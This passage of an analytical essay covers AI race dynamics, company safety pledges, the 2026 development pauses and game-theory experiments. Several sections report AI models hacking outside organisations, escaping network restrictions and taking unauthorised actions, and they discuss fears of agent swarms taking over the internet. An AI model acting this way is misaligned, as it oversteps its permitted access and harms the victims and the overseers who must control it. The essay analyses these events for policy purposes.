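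Knowing that a method works can be enough to speed up a follower. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) give the example of OpenAI's o1, which showed in September 2024 that models could solve harder problems by reasoning for longer before they answered. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader that speeds up often pulls its competitors along. If they are right, a leader that stopped would also deprive its competitors of some future discoveries. But Epoch points out that even a company that instantly understood a new method would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, so copying can shorten a lead to a few months but probably can't remove it.

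The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to make their models harder to copy by hiding the models' full reasoning and looking for suspicious use. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. But resellers in China still offer access through foreign servers, and some sell the outputs as training data. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't hide the code that a model writes or the actions it takes. CNAS (2026) adds that companies can't simply ban distillation, because many developers use it legitimately, often to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it.

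If these defences work, L rises but k falls, because a follower that copies less also loses less when the leader stops. Suppose they double the American lead from 6.5 months to 13 and reduce k from 0.5 to zero. The formula then gives a pause of 13 months with or without the defences. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, so blocking distillation may still make the world safer.

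If k is high, the United States could slow AI development in both countries without a treaty, as *America First* suggests. The paper calls this speculation and calls for measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones. The idea is much less promising for a single American company. Its domestic competitors have comparable computing power and do their own leading research, so k is probably low and the company's pause would last little longer than its lead.

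### Too early or too late

Amodei compares trying to fix dangerous AI by studying the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A leader that had stopped then would have used its lead to study systems that couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. Its followers would have caught up, leaving it no lead for later.

A developer that waits to use its lead may act after the danger has already arrived. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If that is right, a developer that saves its lead for late 2027 will use it too late, at least for this danger.

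When the leader should pause depends on how much more useful a pause becomes with waiting and how likely it is to come too late. Suppose that each month of waiting makes a pause 5 percent more useful, because researchers will have better models to study, but carries a 10 percent chance that a dangerous system arrives first and makes the pause worthless. Waiting a month then multiplies the expected value of the pause by 1.05 × 0.9, or about 0.95, so the leader should pause now. If the chance is only 3 percent, the multiplier is about 1.02 and the leader should wait.

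A company may also lose its lead while it waits. If a competitor has a 20 percent chance of overtaking it each month, which is lower than the turnover in Epoch's index would suggest, the 1.02 falls to about 0.81. The United States has stayed ahead of China since at least 2023, so the risk is much smaller for a country. This makes Aschenbrenner's plan to save the lead for the most dangerous period more reasonable for the United States than for any one of its companies. Some precautions, such as protecting models from theft or letting in outside evaluators, don't improve with waiting, and a developer can take them long before it has a dangerous system.

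### When a small lead grows

Recursive self-improvement could make waiting to use a lead more attractive, because a small lead might grow. AI already seems to be speeding up AI research. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought much of the increase came from AI itself. The estimate covers only one company, so it doesn't show that Anthropic is pulling away from competitors that use AI in the same way.

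A lead can grow in capability while staying the same length in months. Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader six months later, and the pace of progress doubles every six months. If the leader gains 6 units of capability in the first half-year, it gains 12 in the second and 24 in the third. The follower is always six months behind, so the gap between them also grows from 6 units to 12 to 24. The leader could still pause for six months before the follower caught up, but if it misjudged the pause by a few weeks, it would lose much more ground in capability than before.

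Measured in months, the lead grows only if the leader gains more from automated research than the follower will when it reaches the same level. Epoch's essay and Parrack give the same reason to expect this, which is that more chips can run more AI researchers. The leader's advantage could therefore widen even if the ratio of its computing power to the follower's stayed the same. The leader could also keep its best models to itself, leaving followers less to copy.

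Arbel and Tokson doubt that the advantage would last. They expect diminishing returns and think hardware and electricity will eventually limit progress more than ideas do. They argue that competitors will catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves, unless the growth from self-improvement is exponential. China's electricity supply would help it catch up, but its shortage of chips would hold it back.

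If the lead does grow, the leader may become less willing to use it to slow down, even though it has more time to spare. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, describe races with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the one before. They think evenly matched rivals would do better to agree to a truce, but a side that is already winning such a race has a reason to go faster. Amodei's answer, in his November essay, is a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

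### If AI is not a race

All of this assumes that a lead of a few months matters. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that it usually doesn't. Thomas Edison may have won the electricity "race", and he got rich, but the balance of power between countries didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford started making cars early, but Toyota is now as important as the companies they founded.

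Alexander thinks AI is more like stealth bombers than nuclear weapons. A country either had nuclear weapons or didn't, but when the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies still had planes that were slightly worse. In his view, a country two years behind would likewise have somewhat weaker AI, which could decide a badly timed war but would otherwise make little difference. The country could also steal the technology and catch up.

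Alexander makes one exception, for a hard takeoff, in which AI passes some threshold and improves itself enormously within days or even overnight. A six-month lead could then be decisive. But like Katzke and Futerman, he thinks AI is hardest to control during such a leap, and he expects people would almost certainly lose control of it. He concludes that there is no race a country must win if AI is a normal technology, and that alignment should be the main concern if AI is the kind of technology that makes a race decisive.

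Arbel and Tokson reach a similar view of the contest between the United States and China. Like Anthropic, they see no finish line, but they think any lead is temporary and customers switch easily between models. They accept that leads in some military technologies, including stealth aircraft, have lasted for decades, but those leads rest on factories and manufacturing skill that are hard to copy. They think an American lead in AI is worth having, but no more so than a lead in any other industry, and that it doesn't justify giving up ordinary safety rules. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks the United States should not simply stop while China continues, but asks how having a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too.

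This view weakens the case for seeking a lead. If a developer can fall a few months behind and lose only some customers, it can spend time on safety without first getting ahead. It also has less reason to hurry to keep dangerous AI out of a rival's hands, since the rival will soon have something similar anyway.

Gradual progress, which Mazarr forecasts, would also weaken parts of the case against racing. The follower would have little reason to attack, and the leader would have little reason to abandon its precautions to stay ahead. Researchers would also have a chance to learn from each failure before the next system arrived.

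Alexander considers only a normal technology or an overnight leap. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections fall between the two, with a takeoff that lasts months or years. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress doubled in speed within a year is closer to this middle case than to either of his. Alexander was sceptical of hard takeoffs when he wrote the essay, but he has since contributed to Plan A, so he may now give fast progress more weight. In a takeoff that lasted a year, a six-month lead could matter a great deal, and there might still be time to use it.

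AI could also be dangerous without giving anyone a decisive advantage. A swarm of agents that took over the internet, as Amodei fears, would do enormous damage even if its developer were only weeks ahead and gained nothing. Any developer that reached the same level could cause the same disaster. A pause by the leader would then delay the danger only briefly, unless the follower also slowed down or had learned from the leader how to make its own system safe.

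## Whether developers use their leads for safety

A lead that lasts long enough helps only if the developer gives some of it up for safety. The leading companies have published rules about when they would hold back, and several of these rules depend on what competitors do.

### Rules that depend on competitors

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of work on AGI could become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

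In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. If OpenAI kept this promise, the leader would lose a close competitor and could be more careful. But OpenAI would decide whether the leader was careful enough to deserve help, and its founders had started the company because they distrusted Google's lab. The Charter also says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", so the company planned to compete hard until a rival got that close. The Charter contains no similar promise to slow down if OpenAI is ahead.

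OpenAI published a newer statement of its aims, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), in April 2026, though the Charter was still on its website in June. A comparison on index.vn found that the new statement leaves out the Charter's promise to step aside, and called the change on competition a "180-degree shift". OpenAI may still consider itself bound by the Charter, but a competitor would be unwise to count on that.

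OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and while it is developing one that reaches Critical. In most cases, OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and it promised to halt development until it had.

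Another clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the line "we may adjust our requirements" in OpenAI's shorter summary, but these conditions make the clause stricter than that line suggests.

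The clause makes some sense for misuse. A terrorist who can get help from an unprotected model gains little from a second one, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm once such a model is available. The clause makes much less sense for AI that escapes human control, because a second careless developer adds a second system that could escape.

Even for misuse, small increases in risk from several companies could add up to a large one. Suppose a competitor's unprotected model creates a 10 percent chance of a severe attack each year, and weaker safeguards at each of five other companies would add an independent 1 percent chance. Each company could call its own contribution small, but the total would rise to about 14 percent. If every company had to be only slightly more protective than the least careful developer, that developer would in effect set the standard for all of them.

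The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contained a broader reservation. Google warned that it might not adopt the framework's protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic had pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards, but in February 2026 it added an exception. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, quoting Axios, the company will stop holding back dangerous AI once it thinks it has lost its "significant lead". Anthropic argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. It also plans to match any strong safety measures its competitors adopt, unless it can't despite considerable effort.

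### If everyone waits for a significant lead

Anthropic's exception is a reasonable rule for a company acting alone, because a developer that pauses when it is level with a reckless competitor gives up its position and hardly delays the danger. The rule works less well if every developer adopts it.

Suppose that all of them treat three months as a significant lead, and that followers keep up their pace when the leader pauses.

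| Gap at the start | Leader pauses for | Follower pauses for | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0 months | 0 months | 1 month |
| 4 months | 1 month | 0 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 0 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | 9 months | 0 months | 3 months |

Developers that are nearly level never pause, no matter how dangerous their systems are, even if each would stop if the other did. A clear leader pauses only until its lead shrinks to three months. To pause again, it must first extend its lead, which gives it a reason to race between pauses.

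American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so they would usually be in the first two rows. The leader could pause for longer if the follower depended on copying it. If half of the follower's pace came from the leader's progress, a leader four months ahead could pause for two months instead of one.

The rule also depends on how large the leader thinks its lead is. A company that overestimates a competitor's unreleased models will start again too early, or never stop. "Significant" could mean anything from a few weeks to a year, so the company keeps a lot of discretion over when the rule applies.

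### The first Claude

In the summer of 2022, long before it had any of these rules, Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, and Amodei decided not to release it yet. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that he wanted more safety testing and hoped to avoid starting a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race started anyway. According to TIME, the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the release by roughly six months in all because it was not sure how safe the model was.

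This case comes close to what we would expect if a lead made development safer. Anthropic seemed to be ahead, no accident had forced it to stop, and it used the time for testing. But its restraint did not slow OpenAI down, and the lead was gone after three months. Anthropic was also a start-up of about 50 people at the time, with much less to lose by waiting than a company with shareholders and large customers.

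### Pauses after incidents

The pauses of 2026 began after OpenAI's AI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI announced the hack on July 21, and that Anthropic announced on July 30 that Claude had hacked three organisations. Anthropic discovered these hacks by reviewing 141,000 test runs.

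OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Later it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) of the latest models it planned to release. When OpenAI published this account on August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold.

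OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in and early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It used the time to isolate risky work from the internet and to monitor its models more closely. The monitoring alone takes about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

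The 2025 framework had not prepared OpenAI well for a Critical model. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the rewrite was still under way. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical. To its credit, OpenAI had paused some of the work on Astra before it was sure of this.

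Anthropic also paused some training, though at first it did not appear to have done so. On August 14 it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It disclosed the pause about two weeks later. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that the pause covered unreleased models, lasted several weeks, and came after the incidents that the company had announced in July.

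During its pauses, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and assigned the researchers who normally train new models to security and safeguard work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. Axios also observed that neither company was stopping altogether.

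The two companies' pauses probably overlapped, although OpenAI may not have known it. If Anthropic had announced its pause when it began, OpenAI would have had less reason to fear falling behind. An unannounced pause still gives a company time for safety work, but it doesn't persuade competitors to slow down.

OpenAI again halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a model in training got past its network restrictions on September 20. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. On September 28, OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's successor. KTVU reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI was still holding the model back, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18.

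OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint than the short training pauses, because the company gave up a product it could have sold while it was preparing to list on the stock market. It also did not wait for competitors to hold back. But OpenAI acted because the model had behaved badly, and there is no sign that the company felt comfortably ahead of its competitors.

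### What competitors did meanwhile

Most other developers kept releasing models. Ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September, according to a count by the newspaper Nikkei, cited by NDTV. Large American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, launched or updated at least 10 to 12 in the same month.

On September 18, Google said that its Gemini AI had hacked into three companies in May during a cybersecurity test. Also in September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile blog post about Anthropic's plans.

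These releases suggest that the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were not enough to make the rest of the industry wait. They don't prove that anyone sped up to exploit a competitor's pause, because a model released in September has usually been in development for months, and NDTV's American count includes minor variants.

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their most important work while they were close competitors, which suggests that a developer can sometimes pause even with a rival close behind. But the two OpenAI pauses whose length is known total 25 days, and even a company with a lead of only a few months could pause that long without losing its lead.

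The companies also had selfish reasons to act. An AI that hacks outsiders can bring its developer lawsuits, lost customers and investigations, whatever competitors do. These were mostly private disasters, in the earlier sense, rather than shared ones. Developers may therefore be quick to repair a fault that has already embarrassed them but still be unwilling to give up a lead to prevent a disaster that would hurt everyone and hasn't happened yet. Aschenbrenner's plan for using a lead depends on developers being willing to give it up for that purpose.

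### Anthropic's November delay

On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay that fits his plan better. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei called the delays costly. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the pretraining delay.

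Anthropic planned to use a six-week delay in training its next model to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, has built restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights, and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic is also reviewing its training data. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, and it will resume general releases when it is better at detecting and preventing misuse.

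A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic did not make the delay conditional on anyone else slowing down, so it seems to have done more than its February policy requires of a company without a significant lead. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer giving up time before something went wrong, although the summer's incidents must have influenced the decision.

The delay is also narrower than a pause in development. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, so its capabilities can keep improving while it waits to pretrain the next model. Holding back general release protects people from misuse but doesn't slow progress inside the company.

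In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. A rival that thinks current methods can't make AI safe would consider six weeks far too short.

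Zvi Mowshowitz belongs to this second group. He interprets Amodei as believing that good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. If that belief is right, a six-week delay makes sense, because it is long enough to secure servers and retrain staff. It is probably much too short to solve a basic scientific problem in alignment. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's record as mixed, since the company only sometimes does the right thing when it is to its own disadvantage in the near term.

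### Waiting before a model builds its successor

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period before a newly trained model that advances the frontier can be used to develop future models. Safety work is exempt, so people can study the new model and use it for alignment research during that time. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

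How much the wait costs depends on how useful the new model is for research. Suppose it makes research x times as fast as the old model did. During a wait of w days researchers carry on with the old model, so the work they lose is equivalent to

w(1 − 1/x) days

of research with the new one.

| Waiting period | New model speeds up research by 20% | New model doubles the speed | New model makes it five times as fast |
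|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days lost | 7 days lost | 11 days lost |
| 60 days | 10 days lost | 30 days lost | 48 days lost |
| 90 days | 15 days lost | 45 days lost | 72 days lost |

The rule sets a company back only a little while AI gives research a modest boost, but sets it back more as AI systems take over the work. Aschenbrenner wants the leader to slow down at that later stage, and a waiting period would make it do so automatically. But if only one company waits, its competitors also gain more at that stage, so Anthropic will be more tempted to drop its voluntary rule when the rule matters most. Amodei's case for a law rests partly on this problem.

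A waiting period limits the number of generations, but not how much each one improves on the last. If every generation needs help from the one before, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 a year, and a 90-day wait allows about four. Four very large improvements could still be more than safety researchers can handle. Common Dreams reports a related criticism from Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI, who called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

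The waiting period is one of five principles Amodei proposes for legislation. Companies would also have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and developers would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. These rules would bind a developer whether or not it was ahead, which would remove the main weakness of Anthropic's February policy.

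### Commercial explanations

Critics have suggested that when companies slow down, or call for others to do so, they do it because it is good for business. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising that power. In June 2026, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic proposed a global pause. The Executive Brief reports that critics saw the proposal as cover for the company's coming stock market listing. The technology journalist Tae Kim accused Anthropic of spreading fear.

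An unflattering timeline in The Next Web shows that within six months Anthropic weakened its safety pledge, withheld its most powerful model, called for an industry slowdown, released the model anyway and filed to list its shares. This sequence shows that Anthropic's caution had limits, but not that it was fake, because a company that sincerely wanted time for testing would also withhold a model and release it later.

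Both companies also had financial reasons to hurry. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* points out that each new capability could help OpenAI and Anthropic justify their valuations, funding rounds and infrastructure spending. Anthropic's most expensive delay came too late to help it sell shares. It listed on November 19 and raised $81 billion, then announced the delay 11 days later, when its value had fallen from $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic announced the bad news only after it had raised the money.

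Another commercial explanation is that leading companies want regulation to protect their position. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating frontier companies with "armies of lawyers" lets incumbents write the rules and shut others out. This could explain why Anthropic wants a law, but it explains the delay less well, because Anthropic could have lobbied for the same law without postponing its own model. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project worry that government approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

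Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, judges Anthropic by its lobbying. He agrees with many of Amodei's proposals, but says the company has supported only one federal bill. The industry drafted that bill in October, and it would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock thinks a company would behave this way if it wanted to reach recursive self-improvement with as little oversight as possible.

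His evidence is more damaging than the timing of the share sale, because supporting a strong bill would have required a smaller sacrifice from Anthropic than delaying a model. Amodei has promised to make legislation one of his top priorities, but Bullock expects Anthropic to oppose strong safety laws anyway. He proposes testing this by writing the bill that Amodei's essay describes and asking whether the company supports it.

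## Whether rivals can trust each other enough to hold back

A company that pauses alone can't pause for long without losing ground to its competitors. It could pause for longer if they paused too, and the same is true of each competitor. One way to arrange this is conditional cooperation, in which each company holds back as long as the others do and races if they race. No court has to enforce this rule, but each company must expect the others to hold back and must find out quickly if they don't.

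### When safe development survives

Han and colleagues' race game in *To regulate or not* shows how much trust holding back takes. Two developers compete for a large prize at the end of a fixed number of steps. Each can work safely, or skip precautions and move s times as fast. A developer that always skips them has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings, and one that skips them half the time has half that risk.

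Suppose s is 1.5 and the prize is worth far more than anything earned along the way. Two safe developers each get half the prize. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they finish in two-thirds of the time, so each earns 1.5 times as much per unit of time if it avoids a setback. With the risk of a setback included, each earns 0.75(1 − p) on average. If only one developer is unsafe, it wins and earns 1.5(1 − p) on average, while the safe one gets nothing. The last column of the table shows how likely the rival must be to play safe for safety to be the better choice.

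| Setback risk p | Safe against safe | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe | Trust needed to play safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | No amount is enough |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 82% |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 43% |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 18% |

When p is 60 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and from about 67 percent it is a stag hunt. Han and colleagues simulate a population of developers that copy whichever strategy earns more. Safe development takes over when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78 percent here. The trust needed falls below one half at the same point. Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would do better if all were safe. Below 33 percent, the developers are better off taking the risk, although the game leaves out most of the harm a setback could do to others.

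Han and colleagues also include a conditional strategy that plays safe in the first round and then copies the rival's last move. In a short race for a big prize, the risk must be as high for this strategy to succeed as for one that is always safe, because copying an unsafe rival from the second round on stops the gap from growing but doesn't close it, so the rival still wins. In a long race, where developers earn most of their money along the way, being too trusting in the first round loses a developer little. The conditional strategy then does better than unconditional safety if unsafe developers are seldom caught. If they are often caught, it does worse, because a developer that copies unsafe behaviour gets caught too.

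Conditional cooperation is therefore weakest if the AI race ends decisively. It looks more promising if the race is a long contest for customers, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can pace each other successfully.

### What people did

In July 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reported an experiment in which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid people to play a version of this game. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338. Each person played as a company racing against one anonymous competitor.

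A safe choice moved the company one step, and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps and earned more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The company in front when the race ended won 100 points, worth £2. The winner, but not the loser, then risked losing everything. The probability of that loss was the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

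With a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player who always makes the same choice can expect these points:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 48.6 | 27.2 |

This is a stag hunt, and a player should be safe only if it thinks its rival is at least 68 percent likely to be safe too. All-safe and all-unsafe are both stable when the maximum risk is between about 52 and 92 percent. Below that range only all-unsafe is stable, and above it only all-safe is.

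However, the all-safe outcome is fragile because it assumes that players never change their behaviour during the race. A player who is unsafe once and safe afterwards finishes half a step ahead of a rival who is always safe, and wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, the player takes on only a 10 percent chance of a setback by doing this. Once such strategies are possible, being safe whatever the rival does is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy the rival. Someone who copies an unsafe rival at that level loses the race but avoids the setback, and comes out ahead on average.

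Before collecting their data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's taste for gambling would affect their choices. Neither prediction came true. From the second round on, people made the unsafe choice 56 percent of the time at both risk levels. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, and people in it made the unsafe choice 64 percent of the time.

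People's choices depended more on what their rival had just done. Among players who had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were 80 to 90 percent higher if their rival had been unsafe in the last round. People who were unsafe in the first round also tended to be unsafe later. If real developers behave this way, a single visible act of carelessness could lead rivals to be careless too, and visible restraint could also spread.

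Players who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead, but the evidence is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each extra step of lead was associated with a fifth to a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. This was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. Among players who had just been unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to be unsafe again. The researchers also found the pattern while exploring the data after their predictions had failed, so it needs testing in a new experiment. The pattern does fit the models in which a leader relaxes and a follower gambles.

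### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano made the unsafe choice 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so 33 percent of the time, and Google's three Gemini models did so 73 to 83 percent. Humans did so 56 percent of the time.

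Behaviour varied widely around these averages. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafely almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. People differed from one another much more than runs of a single model did. Telling a model to act as a risk-lover instead of a very cautious executive raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, but people's measured taste for risk was almost unrelated to their choices.

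It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. The researchers' main test of comprehension used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory. The results are some evidence of how language models respond to prompts, but very little evidence of how AI companies would treat each other.

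The human experiment is more relevant to companies, but it differs from a real race. The players were strangers competing for a bonus of at most £5, and they saw every move their rival made. Companies expect to face each other for years, which should make cooperation easier, but they can't see most of what happens inside a competitor, which should make it harder. A disaster in the game hurt only the winner, so the players had no reason to fear their rival's carelessness for its own sake. The tendency to copy a rival is the result most likely to carry over, because experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma have found it too.

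### Sharing technology with the follower

A follower that holds back gives up its chance of winning, so it may want something in return. In the draft model by Stafford and Trager, the leader shares knowledge in exchange. Two states do research that produces discoveries at random. Each discovery brings immediate benefits, and one of them will be a transformative AI that ends the race, but nobody knows which. Research also causes accidents that hurt both states.

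Under the pact, the follower stops its research and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. The follower gets useful technology without paying for research, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and fewer accidents happen because only one state is experimenting. If either state breaks the pact, both go back to racing.

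Whether both states keep the pact depends on how far behind the follower is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a follower that is one discovery behind breaks the pact because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. If the follower is two behind, both states keep the pact. If it is three or more behind, the leader breaks the pact because it will probably win anyway and would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

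Higher stakes can make the pact easier to keep. In the same example, if losing the race is only a quarter as bad, the leader refuses to share at any gap because it no longer fears losing enough to give something up for certainty. If each discovery brings only small immediate benefits, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without compensation, which supports the claim that a large lead makes development safer. If those benefits are very large, the rivals race however wide the gap. Since AI companies already earn billions from their present models, a follower seems unlikely to give up without compensation.

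A leader that is far ahead may no longer have a reason to keep its side of a bargain, which is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to make China an offer once the United States is clearly going to win. Paying the follower in money can fail for the same reason. The leader's advantage grows while the follower does no research, until the leader can safely stop paying. A follower that expects this refuses the deal at the start. Sharing technology instead keeps the follower close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the deal.

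The pact can survive even if one side can't check what the other is doing. In one version of the model, the follower can do research in secret, and the leader finds out only if there is an accident. The follower may still prefer to keep the pact if transformative AI is many discoveries away, or if accidents are common or severe. In another version, the follower can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. A leader that has been unlucky in its research may have nothing to hand over, and the pact may collapse even though nobody cheated. Stafford and Trager don't consider a case in which both sides can hide their work from each other.

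Their real example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the bargain that Aschenbrenner cites. The superpowers first proposed only a ban on transferring nuclear weapons technology. They added the promise of civilian nuclear technology after other countries, including some that could nearly build a bomb, objected that they would get nothing in return. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. However, some historians doubt that the treaty was such a bargain, and there is evidence that help with civilian nuclear power makes countries more likely to seek a bomb.

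A more basic limitation of the pact for AI is that the leader never slows down. The leader might be more careful without a competitor, as Stafford and Trager suggest, but the pact doesn't require this. The follower must also accept that the leader will get transformative AI first. A government that considers defeat as bad as extinction would hardly agree to that in exchange for last year's technology. And the United States is currently trying to keep its AI technology away from China, which is the opposite of what the pact requires of a leader.

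### Letting competitors check

Companies would find it easier to cooperate if they could see each other holding back. In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and then global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do something similar, according to *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

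Evaluators with roughly an employee's access could look at a company's unreleased models, training plans and records of chip use. They could confirm within days that the company had stopped a training run, while competitors might otherwise find out only when the next model came out. Speed matters because, in the race game, a company that copies its rival's behaviour after a delay stays behind by whatever the rival gained in the meantime.

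The evaluators would need to tell competitors enough to reassure them without revealing trade secrets. A short statement that a company had not started its next large training run might be enough. But a company that invites an evaluator can ask it to leave, and competitors may wonder how independent the evaluator is. A law that gave evaluators a right of access would help with both problems.

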